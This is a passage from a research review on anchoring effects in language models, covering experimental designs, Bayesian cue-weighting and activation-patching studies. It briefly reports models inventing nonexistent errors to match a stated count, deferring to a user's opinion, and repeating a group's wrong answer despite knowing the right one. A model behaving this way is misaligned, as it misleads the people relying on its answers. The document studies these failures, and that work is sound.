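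*Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)* (2025) uses anchors to change people's beliefs and estimate the effects of those beliefs, which would make little sense if anchors changed only how people use a scale. It reports that anchoring effects persist and are specific to the concept in question, and interprets this as support for selective accessibility. *Fooling with facts* favors scale distortion because its anchors worked and were on the same scale as the predictions. However, it did not test anchors in other units and recommends that later research do so.

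A different objection comes from experiments in which the anchor is not a number. Oppenheimer and colleagues (2008) found that people who had drawn long lines gave higher numerical estimates than people who had drawn short ones, even when the quantity was not a length. There is no scale of pounds or metres here for the anchor to distort. The effect depended on the line's length relative to its surroundings, and Oppenheimer and colleagues suggest that drawing a long line primes a general sense of largeness.

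Some of the best evidence for scale distortion comes from an attempt to prevent it. In *Variations on anchoring*, some participants had to estimate the weights of both a fox and an elephant and imagine them on a numerical scale before the usual anchor question. If anchoring occurs because people translate weight into kilograms inconsistently, two fixed points should make the translation more stable, and the anchoring effect did disappear. But this instruction also makes everyone think of one low and one high number. In the same study, a second anchor in the opposite direction weakened the effect of the first, so the two numbers may have offset each other.

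The theory therefore explains sequential estimates in one unit better than the effect of the standard comparative question. Bahník reaches a similar conclusion and thinks scale distortion probably contributes little, if anything, to the standard effect.

### 7,300 metres and 7.3 kilometres

Changing the unit also changes the digits, which complicates the experiments with pounds and tons. Wong and Kwong (2000), in *Is 7300 m equal to 7.3 km?*, found that an anchor of 7,300 m led to higher numerical estimates than an anchor of 7.3 km, although the two lengths are the same. In a second experiment, 228 acted as a high or low anchor depending on the size of the number people had to estimate. A third used anchors with minus signs, and again the size of the digits mattered rather than the value they expressed. Wong and Kwong conclude that people hold the anchor in short-term memory as a bare number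 with a unit or sign attached.

This supports numeric priming. It counts against selective accessibility, because a length of 7,300 m should bring to mind the same facts as 7.3 km. Adjustment also predicts no difference, unless people adjust from the digits and ignore the unit. The unit does matter under scale distortion, but for a different reason. An anchor should affect answers given in the same unit, and larger digits on an unrelated scale should have no effect.

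Bahník warns that studies supporting numeric priming have tended not to replicate. The elephant experiment doesn't fit numeric priming either, because the median elephant weighed 3 tons, and such a small number should have lowered the estimates that followed the comparison.

### Asking a model about one weight in five ways

Suppose a model's median estimate of the weight of an old cast-iron street letter box is 400 kg. A random-number generator produces 150 or 1,000 kg, and the experimenter asks the model whether the letter box is heavier or lighter than that. After the model answers, the experimenter makes five copies of the conversation and asks a different question in each.

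| Question after the anchor in kilograms | If only the response changed | If the belief changed |
|---|---|---|
| Weight in kilograms | Shift towards the anchor | Shift towards the anchor |
| Weight in pounds | Little or no shift, unless the model converts from kilograms | Shift in the same proportion |
| Rating in words, from "very light" to "very heavy" for something found in a street | Same rating after both anchors | Lighter rating after the low anchor |
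| Ranking by weight among other street objects | Same place after both anchors | Lower place after the low anchor |
| Choice of an object that weighs about the same | Same object after both anchors | Lighter object after the low anchor |

For the numerical answers, the experimenter can calculate how much of the shift survives the change of unit:

carry-over = ln(pounds after high ÷ pounds after low) ÷ ln(kilograms after high ÷ kilograms after low)

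If the medians in kilograms are 300 with the low anchor and 600 with the high anchor, the high anchor doubles the answer. If the medians in pounds are 750 and 1,000, the ratio is 1.33. The carry-over is the natural log of the ratio in pounds divided by the natural log of the ratio in kilograms, which is 0.29/0.69, or about 0.42. It would be 0 if the anchor had no effect on answers in pounds and 1 if it had the same proportional effect as in kilograms. The same formula works for the chosen objects if the experimenter first collects the model's estimates of their weights in separate conversations without an anchor.

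If the anchor shifts the answer in kilograms but not the rating, ranking or chosen object, that would suggest it changed the response rather than the belief. But those questions could also be too coarse to detect a small change in belief. The experiment therefore needs a control that should change the belief, such as telling the model that the letter box is made of thin sheet steel. If this information moves all five answers and the anchor moves only the answer in kilograms, the evidence for a changed response is much stronger. If the anchor moves all five, scale distortion can't be the whole explanation.

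Each outcome fits more than one theory. A model may change its belief because the anchor brought certain facts to mind, or because it treated a random number as evidence. A change confined to kilograms could come from scale distortion, from copying digits, or, as Lewis and colleagues propose, from a reluctance to give extreme answers.

As in other anchoring tests, the model must partly know the objects. Scale distortion assumes an impression of the object that the anchor leaves intact, and the model would have no such impression of an invented object. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* notes that gpt-oss-120b lacked the middle range seen in people, in which they have partial knowledge and rely partly on the anchor. Suitable objects may be hard to find for such a model.

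### Conversions, tokens and ratings

The question about pounds is the weakest of the five for a language model. A model can settle on 300 kg, multiply by 2.2 and report 660 pounds, which carries any distortion of the kilogram scale fully into the answer. It can also convert the anchor into pounds before answering. Either conversion could produce a carry-over near 1, so that result is ambiguous, though a carry-over near 0 is still informative. Reading the trace will catch some conversions, but a model may make others without writing them down.

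Asking the model to choose an object of similar weight avoids part of this problem, even if the model uses kilograms internally. Suppose the low anchor lowers every kilogram figure by a quarter. The letter box and a piano that the model also puts at 400 kg both fall to 300 kg, so the model still matches them. This fails if the model has memorised the piano's weight. The piano then stays at 400 kg while the letter box falls to 300 kg, and the model picks something lighter than the piano even though its impression of the letter box hasn't changed. The objects offered should therefore be about as obscure as the target.

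Models read and write numbers as tokens, which can affect comparisons between units. Depending on the model, "300" may be one token and "1,000" several, and 7,300 m and 7.3 km differ in both digits and tokens. Round numbers are also more common in text, which may draw answers towards 500 in either unit. An anchor may therefore have a smaller effect in pounds for reasons unrelated to scales or beliefs. To check for this, the experimenter can use anchors and expected answers with the same number of digits in both units, repeat the test with numbers written as words, and measure the unanchored answers in each unit.

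Wong and Kwong's manipulation is more useful when the experimenter varies the units of both the anchor and the answer. A model compares a bridge's length with either 7,300 m or 7.3 km, then estimates the length in either metres or kilometres. If the digits matter, 7,300 should produce the higher estimate in both answer units. If the scale matters, the anchor should have more effect when its unit matches the answer's. If only the length matters, changing either unit should not affect the estimated length.

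The labels on a rating scale can affect the ratings. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026), which varies the format, range and sign of the scales models use to score text, cites human research showing that people choose the lower half of a scale less often when its labels run from −5 to +5 than from 0 to 10. Word labels are therefore safer than numbers, and they have to be identical after both anchors. Even then, 400 kg may seem light to a model that has just read "1,000 kg", which would move the rating away from the anchor. Röseler and colleagues found a reversed effect of some kind in people who marked distances on a line. A reversal in a new answer format therefore does not by itself support either theory.

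Bahník's test with intervening questions is less useful for models, because the anchor stays in the input. A lasting effect would be evidence against scale distortion only if the experimenter also deleted the original comparison.

### What the existing model experiments can show

No published study appears to have run the full test on a language model. The closest evidence is a pilot by Jhang in which gpt-4o-mini worked out a combined percentage for two groups after reading an irrelevant high or low number. Jhang averaged the model's five weighted estimates. When the answer scale ran from 0 to 100, the average was 3.27 percentage points higher after the high anchor than after the low one. When it ran from 0 to 13, the difference was 0.87 points after conversion to percentages.

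If the anchor had changed the model's belief about the percentage, most of the difference should have remained after the change of scale, so the result weakly suggests that the anchor changed the response instead. But each condition had only four problems, so a fall of 9.6 points on one problem would be enough to produce the 2.4-point fall in the average difference. One whole step on the shorter scale also equals 7.7 percentage points, so rounding could have hidden some of the shift if the model tended to answer in whole numbers.

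Jhang's later and larger experiment shows why a change of scale is hard to interpret. Four models solved probability problems from 16 scenarios, which contained relevant numbers, such as base rates, instead of irrelevant anchors. When the problems gave percentages, 31% of responses on the 0 to 100 scale repeated one of those numbers, compared with about 1% on the 0 to 13 scale. However, the choice of scale made no reliable difference when Jhang converted the answers and counted those equivalent to one of the numbers. A new scale can therefore stop a model from repeating a number's digits without changing how often it gives an equivalent answer. The models were also 6.8 to 11.5 percentage points less accurate on the shorter scales.

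Multiple-choice experiments with numerical options can't show whether an anchor changed a model's belief or only its response. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) had models answer with a letter, but the options included both anchors. In one question, the correct answer is 27 days and the anchors are 15 and 49. A model that moves towards 49 may believe the period is longer, may treat 49 days as a shorter time than it otherwise would, or may be matching the 49 in the prompt with the 49 in the list.

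The anchoring test in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* has a similar problem. A model playing a marketing manager might decide whether to spend more than 87% of a budget on something, then choose a share from a list of percentages, so the anchor and the options are on the same scale. The model is also making a decision, not estimating a percentage that has a true value. For a quantity such as weight, an experimenter could replace the numbers in the options with objects. A model influenced by an anchor of 1,000 kg would then have to choose a heavier object rather than a larger number.

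## Copying, consistency and reasonable use of the number

A language model's estimate may move towards an anchor because the model repeats a number from its input, keeps its estimate consistent with its earlier reply of "higher" or "lower", or treats the anchor as evidence. The model may also defer to the user who mentioned the anchor, or reproduce the result of a famous experiment described in its training text. Any of these could produce an anchoring index in the human range without adjustment, one-sided facts or a distorted scale, so an experimenter has to rule them out before attributing the result to one of the three theories.

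### Repeating a number

Language models have internal mechanisms for copying earlier text. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes the simplest one, the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes whatever followed it more likely to come next. If a prompt contains "weighs 114 kilograms", an induction head makes "114" more likely the next time the model writes "weighs".

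Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, asked six models to find the language errors in 123 short passages. One prompt overstated the number of errors in the passage by two, and another understated it by two, so the two stated numbers differed by four. The counts reported by two GPT and two Claude models differed by 3.28 to 3.74 on average between the two prompts, equivalent to an anchoring index of 0.82 to 0.94. These models repeated the higher number exactly in 93% to 100% of their answers. The two Gemini models never repeated it, and their counts moved by about 0.2 or less.

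In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found a single real error when the prompt gave no number. When the prompt gave the number as six, GPT-4o listed the same error and five that didn't exist. Yang points out that the experiment can't separate anchoring from imitation or from following instructions. The prompt presented the number as a fact and included an instruction to find that many errors, so a model that followed the instruction would have an index near 1.

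Counting exact repetitions is a useful first check for copying, but it isn't enough, because under the adjustment theory people also repeat an anchor that already seems plausible. A better control is to remove the digits, for example by replacing "1,440" with "the number of minutes in a day". *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) includes a similar test, in which the prompt describes an opinion without using any of the tokens in the answer it favours. If the estimate still shifts without the digits, the model is not simply copying them from the prompt, although it may have worked out the number and then copied that.

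Rewording the sentence around the anchor is a weaker control because it may not stop the model from copying the number. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) reports that copying components kept 7% to 26% of their effect on a word after the researchers removed the cue that normally triggers copying.

Copying can also produce a moderate index when no answer falls between the model's unanchored estimate and the anchor. Suppose a model always estimates a river's length at 300 miles without an anchor. When given an anchor, it repeats the anchor in 40% of samples and answers 300 in the rest. Its average estimate is 220 miles after an anchor of 100 and 380 after an anchor of 500, so an index calculated from means is 0.40. Both medians are 300, so an index calculated from medians is 0. The experimenter therefore needs to look at the individual answers as well as the index.

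### Staying consistent with the first answer

Tam (2014), in *The Role of Context-Driven Response Bias on the Standard Anchoring Effect*, proposes consistency theory, in which people answer the comparative question first and then choose an estimate that agrees with their answer. If the anchor seems plausible, they may have to guess whether the true value is higher or lower. They then move a short way from the anchor in that direction.

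Suppose someone finds any length from 200 to 400 miles plausible for a river. With an anchor of 350 miles, they might guess "shorter" and answer 320. With an anchor of 250, they might guess "longer" and answer 280. The answers differ by 40 miles and the anchors by 100, so the index is 0.40, although neither anchor has changed what they believe about the river. If the anchor is far outside the plausible range, the theory predicts that most people will reject it and estimate independently.

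Tam tested the theory on 102 students with 38 questions. Ten were target questions, whose anchors were the median estimates of a calibration group. The other 28 were fillers, whose anchors were high for some students, low for others and at the median for the rest. Tam expected students to use "greater" and "less" about equally often, so students who mostly answered "less" to fillers with high anchors would lean towards "greater" on the targets. Students with high filler anchors answered "greater" to 69.1% of the target questions, compared with 55.3% among students with low filler anchors, and their target estimates were typically about 23% higher.

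This supports the theory, but it has another possible explanation. A series of large numbers could have created a general sense of largeness, much like the one Oppenheimer and colleagues proposed for people who drew long lines. That would also lead to more "greater" answers and higher estimates.

Over 99% of the students' estimates agreed with their comparative answers, as Jacowitz and Kahneman also found. This agreement is weak evidence for consistency theory because, under any theory, someone who believes the Nile is longer than 800 km will say "greater" and then give an estimate above 800 km.

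Tam also offers a different reason why 27% of people, rather than the expected 15%, placed the quantity above Jacowitz and Kahneman's high anchor. They may have been balancing their use of the two answers across questions, without the anchor changing their beliefs. This explanation can't apply to a language model that receives each question in a new conversation, because it has no earlier answers to balance.

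A model's own reply can still affect what it says next. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) fixed 22 models' answers to one yes-or-no question, such as "Is chess a sport?", and measured the effect on their answers to a second question on the same topic. The two versions of each conversation differed only in the "Yes" or "No" token, so only that token could explain a difference in the second answer. The fixed answer influenced later ones in all 22 models, although it pushed some of them in the opposite direction. Armstrong did not test numerical estimates, where the effect may be smaller.

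Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, hid a model's first answer instead of altering it. Google's Gemma 3 12B chose between two latitudes for a city, received advice and then chose again. It changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the first answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when "xx" replaced it.

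To check whether the model was just copying, Kumaran and colleagues asked it which of two numbers was even and sometimes displayed the wrong choice as the model's own answer. The model changed the displayed answer 74.5% of the time when that answer was wrong, but only 8.8% of the time when it was the model's real answer. A model that was just copying would have kept both kinds of answer equally often.

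The same two controls work for anchoring. The first keeps the comparative question but replaces the model's reply with "xx". If consistency caused the whole effect, estimates after high and low anchors should no longer differ. The second keeps one anchor, say 300 miles, and changes only the recorded reply. Consistency theory predicts estimates above 300 after "Higher" and below 300 after "Lower". The anchor has to be plausible, because a model may correct an obviously false reply. The one-step test with a slot machine contains no reply, so consistency can't explain a shift there.

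### Treating the number as a hint

A number in a question may be evidence about the answer, in which case it can be correct for the model to move its estimate towards that number. The standard way to combine two uncertain sources is to weight each by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance, so a narrow belief gets more weight than a vague one.

Let p be the precision of the model's prior belief, the one it has before seeing the anchor, and let h be the precision of the hint. The estimate is then

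estimate = (p × prior estimate + h × anchor) ÷ (p + h)

With two different anchors and the same prior estimate, the prior term cancels when one estimate is subtracted from the other. The difference between the estimates is h/(p + h) times the difference between the anchors, so

anchoring index = h ÷ (p + h)

Three cases show what this implies:

- **No knowledge.** If p is 0 and h is greater than 0, the index is h/h = 1. The model returns the anchor, however unreliable the hint may be.
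- **Some knowledge.** If p is 4 and h is 1, the index is 1/5 = 0.2. With a prior estimate of 300 miles and anchors of 100 and 500, the estimates are 260 and 340.
- **Near-certainty.** If p is 10,000 and h is 1, the index is about 0.0001, and the anchor has almost no effect.

Jacowitz and Kahneman's average of 0.49 would mean that people gave the anchor almost as much weight as their own knowledge. That might be too much, but we can't tell from the index without some measure of how much they knew and how reliable they had reason to think the anchor was.

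Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, used the same weighted average to study how nine models estimate lengths, positions, distances and durations. A model whose estimates drift towards a fixed value for some other reason can also fit the formula, so a good fit proves little. They therefore made the information less reliable, for instance by blurring an image, and checked whether the model relied more on its prior belief.

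More accurate models generally adapted more in the way the formula predicts. However, GPT-5 Mini, which was almost perfect with text, combined text and images inefficiently, so a capable model doesn't necessarily weigh evidence well. The equivalent test for anchoring is to vary p or h and see whether the index changes accordingly.

### Known facts and invented quantities

The most extreme variation of p comes from PsyAgentBench, the benchmark presented in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*. It runs each classic experiment on familiar material and on invented material with the same structure. For anchoring, these are general-knowledge questions and questions about invented commodities. The prompt calls the experiment either a study of anchoring bias or a routine estimation task. It also describes the model as agreeable or skeptical, or gives it no personality.

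These choices make 12 combinations, each with 150 to 160 usable answers from gpt-oss-120b. The model's median index on known facts stayed at 0 in all six combinations. Its anchoring on invented quantities stayed near-total throughout, with indices of 0.90 to 0.96 when the prompt didn't name the experiment and 0.98 to 1.01 when it did.

These are almost exactly the first and last cases of the formula. If a model has learned the answer, there is no reason for it to follow the anchor. When the quantity is invented, the anchor is the only number available, so returning it may be the most sensible response. The paper gives this interpretation and bias equal weight.

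A model would also have indices of 0 and 1 if it copied the anchor whenever it lacked the answer. The same would be true if it adjusted from the anchor until it reached a plausible value, since any anchor for an invented quantity is already plausible.

To separate these explanations, the experimenter needs questions of graded difficulty, including many where the model has partial knowledge. Suppose the hint has a standard deviation of 100 miles. The formula predicts the following indices:

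| Standard deviation of the model's own belief | Predicted index |
|---|---|
| 50 miles | 0.20 |
| 100 miles | 0.50 |
| 200 miles | 0.80 |

A model that weighs the anchor as a hint should give individual estimates between its own estimate and the anchor, and they should move closer to the anchor as the questions get harder. A model that sometimes copies the anchor would produce two clusters, one at its own estimate and one at the anchor, and the second would grow as the questions get harder. Adjustment also predicts that the index rises with difficulty, but the index should fall when the anchors are further apart. Under the formula, the index should stay the same unless the model treats more distant anchors as less reliable.

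People may fall into two groups when given an anchor. Tam describes an experiment by Schweickart, Tam and Brown in which participants judged whether a number, such as 5,000 metres for the height of Mount McKinley, was a good estimate. Those who said it was good gave estimates at or near it, while the estimates of those who said it was bad were spread out much like unanchored ones. An average anchoring index near 0.5 could therefore come from two such groups, even if neither combined the anchor with its own estimate.

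*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* identifies graded questions as a necessary next step but includes no results from them. Its anchoring results also come from a single model.

### Confidence and the slot machine

Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, studied the range between complete ignorance and certainty. They tested a base, an instruction-tuned and a distilled version from each of the Llama and Qwen families, six models in all. The distilled versions had learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. The 50 questions came from the Open Anchoring Quest Dataset, and the anchors appeared in the slot-machine sentence that Huang and colleagues used.

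For each question, Owusu and Feldman chose nine possible answers and calculated how likely the model was to give each one. They defined confidence as the probability of the most likely answer without an anchor. They measured the effect of the anchor as

shift = ½ × the sum of the absolute changes in the nine probabilities

The shift is 0 if the anchor changes nothing and 1 if all the probability moves to answers that previously had none.

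More confident models shifted less, by about 0.04 for each standard deviation increase in confidence. Accuracy made no reliable difference once the analysis included confidence, so a model that was confidently wrong shifted about as little as one that was confidently right. The relationship with confidence was stronger in the instruction-tuned and distilled models than in the base models. The main results held when Owusu and Feldman expanded the set to 99 questions.

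The weighted average predicts the result for confidence and accuracy, because p depends on how narrow a belief is and not on whether it is true. But part of the relationship follows from the arithmetic of probabilities. If an anchor triples the odds of one of two answers, an answer that starts at 50% rises to 75%, a shift of 25 points, while one that starts at 5% rises to about 14%, a shift of 9 points. A tendency to copy that multiplied the odds by a fixed amount would produce the same pattern, so the result doesn't favour hints over copying.

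The choice of answers also makes copying possible. In Owusu and Feldman's example, the question is how old Gandhi was when he died, the anchors are 64 and 79, and both are among the nine answers. A model could assign "79" a higher probability just because the number appeared recently in its input. An experimenter could remove the anchor from the list of answers and check whether nearby ages, such as 77, become more likely instead.

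High anchors caused larger shifts than low ones, even after Owusu and Feldman accounted for confidence, accuracy and differences between models. The formula does not explain this difference if the two anchors are equally reliable and equally far from the model's prior estimate. In the Gandhi example, the anchors are not equally far from the true age of 78. The measure of shift also ignores direction. The instruction-tuned Qwen model moved towards high anchors on 86% of questions but towards low ones on only 50%, no better than chance. Owusu and Feldman suggest that some of these shifts reflect general instability. Across all models and anchors, 82.5% of shifts were in the expected direction.

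A slot machine provides no information about Gandhi's age, so h should be 0 under the hint account. The index should then also be 0 for any model with some knowledge, whatever its confidence. A consistent shift towards the slot machine's number is therefore not reasonable use of evidence if the model takes the sentence at face value.

The model might give the number some weight anyway, because it was trained on ordinary writing, where a number just before a question usually has something to do with the answer. The weighted average could still describe the model's behaviour, with h set too high. But this version of the account no longer shows that the behaviour is reasonable, and it can fit almost any result unless the researcher measures h separately.

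When the quantity is invented and the number is openly irrelevant, p and h are both 0, so the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined. If the prompt still requires a number, the model may repeat the only one available, and it is hard to call that either a sensible inference or a bias.

The most direct control is to attribute the same number to sources of different reliability, as Jhang did with a random generator and a trusted source. There, gpt-6.1-sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 clearly followed only the trusted source, as the hint account requires.

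Kumaran and colleagues varied reliability more finely by telling Gemma 3 12B that the advice was anywhere from 50% to 100% accurate. The model changed its mind more often when opposing advice was more accurate. However, when its first answer was hidden, opposing advice changed its confidence about 2.6 times as much as it should have under the correct calculation, while supporting advice changed it by nearly the correct amount.

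In a choice between two options, advice that is 50% accurate provides no information. Yet when such advice contradicted the model's first answer, the model usually switched if its initial confidence had been below 77%. The model could not see its first answer, so it would have switched some of the time without advice. Even so, a model can rely more on advice that is more accurate and still give a hint far too much weight.

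### Deferring to the user

A model may follow a number because the user seems to believe it. This overlaps with the hint account, since a user's opinion can be real evidence. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) separated the two by comparing the probability a model gave an outcome when the prompt contained no opinion, when a named stranger believed the outcome would occur, and when the user believed it would. Any extra shift when the belief was the user's rather than the stranger's measures deference to the user in particular.

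The models differed greatly. For GPT-4o-mini, a stranger's opinion raised the log-odds of the outcome by 0.323, and attributing the opinion to the user instead added only another 0.075. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, a stranger's opinion slightly lowered the log-odds, while attributing it to the user instead added 0.624. Starting from a probability of 50%, adding 0.075 to the log-odds gives about 52%, and adding 0.624 gives about 65%. The questions concerned how conversations would end and whether actions were moral or culturally acceptable, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to numerical estimates.

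The same design works with anchors. One prompt attributes 500 miles to a random-number generator, another to a stranger and a third to the user. If only the user's number changes the model's estimate, the model is deferring to the user. The user should be no more likely than the stranger to know the quantity, so the price of the user's own house would be unsuitable.

The wording of the task can also encourage deference to the number. The prompt in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* describes its numbers as hints that may or may not be relevant, but also tells the model to make an educated guess from the information provided. A model that uses the hints is at least partly following instructions. Experiments on people can have the same problem. When Mussweiler and colleagues tested car experts, the anchor was the price the experimenter said he had in mind.

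### Remembering the experiment

Language models have read about anchoring. One that recognises the wheel-of-fortune experiment could simply repeat the published medians.

PsyAgentBench shows that naming an experiment in the prompt can greatly change a model's answers. In Asch's conformity experiment, people judge the length of a line after hearing others all give the same wrong answer. gpt-oss-120b gave the group's wrong answer 83.3% of the time when the prompt named the experiment, and never when it did not. In some of these wrong answers, the model stated the correct length before giving the group's answer.

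Llama 3.3 70B followed the group 46.2% of the time when the prompt named the experiment and described the model as agreeable, but only 3.8% of the time when strings of invented symbols replaced the lines. The drop suggests the model had learned something specific to the familiar version of the experiment.

Naming the experiment had almost no effect on anchoring, and the anchoring index was higher on invented material, so gpt-oss-120b was unlikely to be reproducing published answers. These results don't rule out recognition, because a model may identify the experiment from the comparative question alone. It could also have learned that estimates generally follow anchors and applied this to quantities it had never seen.

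As another check, *CogGym* (2026) gave models the materials from published studies and asked for each paper's title. Proprietary models gave the exact title 3.26% of the time and open-weight models 0.11%, and recognition did not seem to affect how closely their answers matched people's. But a model may have learned a study's result without being able to give its title.

Changing the materials is more reliable. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) used the original anchors of 10 and 65 and other pairs 55 apart, from 15 and 70 up to 35 and 90. A model can't match the new numbers to the famous pair, but it can still recognize the famous question, so the experimenter should replace both. To test whether the model is acting out the general lesson that people's estimates move toward the number, the experimenter could falsely tell it that they move away. If the model's estimates then move away too, it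 is following the description of the experiment.

### When the controls remove the effect

Some controls also remove conditions that the human theories need. Deleting the comparative question rules out consistency as an explanation, but it also removes the step that starts selective accessibility. Using invented quantities prevents the model from recalling published answers, but it also leaves the model with no relevant facts to retrieve and no impression of the quantity to express on a distorted scale. Using an openly random number rules out reasonable use of a hint, but the most recent models barely respond to such numbers on average.

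An experimenter can instead keep an informative number and calculate how far it should move the estimate. Suppose the spread of a model's belief about a river's length is 50 miles, and the prompt says that a source's errors typically have a spread of 100 miles. The formula gives an index of 0.20. If the measured index is 0.45, the information in the number does not justify the extra 0.25. The experimenter can then test whether that excess disappears when the model's reply is hidden, when a stranger replaces the user, or when words replace the digits. If the excess remains in all three tests, the experimenter can check whether it depends on the facts the model retrieves, the value it starts from or the unit in which it answers.

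## Evidence from inside the network

A language model may retrieve facts or pass through candidate values without writing them down. To test for this, researchers have to examine what the network computes between the prompt and the answer. They can read and change these intermediate results in any model with published weights.

In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, each token of the prompt has a state, a long list of numbers that 32 layers update in turn. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward block, which transforms each token's state separately. The last token's final state determines the probabilities for the next token. An anchor can therefore affect the answer only if attention heads carry information from the anchor's tokens to the last token, directly or through other tokens, and the theories differ on what that information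 is.

### Activation patching, step by step

Activation patching copies an internal value from one run of the model into another to test whether that value contributes to an effect. Suppose the correct answer to a question is 27 days. The anchored prompt begins by mentioning a slot machine that stopped on 49. The control prompt replaces the 49 with a string of Xs that has the same number of tokens, so every later token keeps its position.

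1. Run the model on the control prompt, save its internal values and record how strongly it prefers 27 to 49. Suppose the score is 2.0.
2. Run it on the anchored prompt. Suppose the score falls to 0.5.
3. Run the anchored prompt again, but overwrite one value, such as the output of one attention head in layer 10, with the value saved from the control run. The later layers continue from there.
4. Compare the scores. If the score is now 1.4, the replacement has undone 0.9 of the 1.5-point fall, or 60%.
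5. Repeat with other heads, layers and tokens.

Copying can also go the other way, from the anchored run into the control run, and the two directions can give different results, as Heimersheim and Nanda explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024). If two heads carry the anchor's effect and either one is enough, restoring one of them to its control value changes nothing, because the other still carries the effect. Inserting either head's anchored value into the control run, however, produces the effect. If the effect needs both heads, restoring either one removes it, and inserting only one does nothing. Networks can also compensate for a disrupted component, so a small result doesn't prove that the component is unimportant. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, backup components compensated for about 70% of the loss.

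A positive result supports only the claim that changing this value changes the answer on these prompts. It also concerns only what differs between the two prompts, which here includes both the number 49 and whether the slot machine shows a number at all. A head that responds to any number would look the same as one that responds to the number's size. Patching between anchors of 49 and 15 would tell them apart.

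### Ten questions in one Llama model

Huang and colleagues patched Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on six two-step and four one-step questions, all of which had counted as anchored in their behavioural tests. Their comparison run was not a prompt without an anchor. They took the anchored prompt and added random noise to the tokens of interest, including the anchor, the words "higher" and "lower", the model's first answer and the subject of the question. Then they restored one state at a time and measured how far the model's original answer came back:

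recovery = D(original, noisy) − D(original, restored)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Here, the probabilities are for the first token of the estimate.

On two-step questions, restoring the anchor or the words "higher" and "lower" in the attention modules partly recovered the original answer, but these tokens did not clearly matter more than the subject of the second question. In the feed-forward blocks, they mattered less than the subject. Their influence appeared only before the middle layers. The irrelevant numbers in one-step questions also had some effect, but it was smaller than the subject's and rarely appeared in higher layers.

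Huang and colleagues found that restoring the model's first answer, "Higher" or "Lower", had little effect while noise still obscured the anchor. This may not count against the theory that models choose an estimate consistent with their first answer. "Higher" is useless without a readable anchor, so restoring it alone might do nothing even if consistency caused the whole anchoring effect. A fairer test would add noise only to the first answer.

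The recovery measure also records only how much a token helps to reproduce the original answer, not whether it pulls the estimate towards the anchor. Because the measure covers only one token of the answer, it may miss a change from 300 to 3000 if both numbers begin with the same token.

### Pathways in four models

Owusu and colleagues used a larger and more controlled set of prompts, with 100 questions from the Open Anchoring Quest Dataset, nine lettered options for each, and the slot-machine and X-string prompts described above. They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and rotated the options so that a preference for one letter could not produce the effect. Their score is

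m = logit(letter of the correct answer) − logit(letter of the anchor)

A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before turning the scores into probabilities. The correct letter is eᵐ times as likely as the anchor's letter. The anchor's effect is the change in this score:

Δm = m(anchored prompt) − m(control prompt)

A negative Δm means the anchor has become more likely relative to the correct answer. In the base Qwen model, high anchors gave an average Δm of −2.29, which reduces the odds of the correct answer over the anchor to about a tenth of what they were. In the base Llama model, the average was −0.31, which reduces those odds by about a quarter.

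Networks of this size have too many connections to patch one by one, so Owusu and colleagues estimated each effect. Roughly, they multiplied the difference in a value between the two runs by the sensitivity of the score to that value. They ranked single components (attention heads and feed-forward blocks) and pathways (the connections from one component to another). To check a ranking, they kept the top-ranked part at its control values, gave everything else its anchored values, and calculated

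recovery = (m with part kept − m anchored) ÷ (m control − m anchored)

With the scores from the earlier example, a selection that gives 1.7 has a recovery of (1.7 − 0.5) ÷ (2.0 − 0.5) = 0.8. They repeated this for selections from 0.1% to 100% and summarised the curve by the area under it. An area near 1 means even small selections recover almost the whole difference.

| Model | Δm, low and high anchors | Recovery from components, low and high | Recovery from pathways, low and high |
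|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | −1.28, −2.29 | 0.705, 0.657 | 0.971, 0.965 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | −3.69, −7.10 | 0.650, 0.627 | 0.962, 0.966 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | −0.12, −0.31 | 0.714, 0.626 | 0.936, 0.971 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | −0.78, −1.41 | 0.657, 0.602 | 0.915, 0.953 |

Randomly chosen pathways scored only 0.25 to 0.33. Owusu and colleagues conclude that anchoring is better understood through pathways than through isolated "biased" components. But part of the pathways' advantage comes from their finer resolution, because keeping a head means keeping all its connections, while a ranking of pathways can keep only the useful ones. Earlier work found the same advantage on other tasks, so it isn't specific to anchoring.

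The models relied on almost the same layers for high and low anchors. Within each model, attribution across layers for the two anchors correlated above 0.99, and about two thirds of the top 5% of pathways were the same. Pathways ranked using one anchor recovered 93% to 98% of the other's effect. This would follow if one process handled both anchors. But both comparisons set a number against a string of Xs, so the shared pathways may partly respond to the presence of a number, whatever its size.

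Pathways transferred less reliably between base and instruction-tuned versions. Recovery across the whole curve stayed at 0.90 or higher, but small selections sometimes failed. For low anchors in the base Qwen model, the top 5% of its own pathways recovered 0.917 of the difference, while the top 5% from its instruction-tuned version recovered 0.291. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, recovery fell from 0.408 with its own pathways to 0.166 with the base model's. Transfer was better for high anchors. However, individual results at the 5% size are unstable. The same Llama model's top high-anchor pathways recovered 0.807 of its low-anchor effect, almost twice as much as its top low-anchor pathways did.

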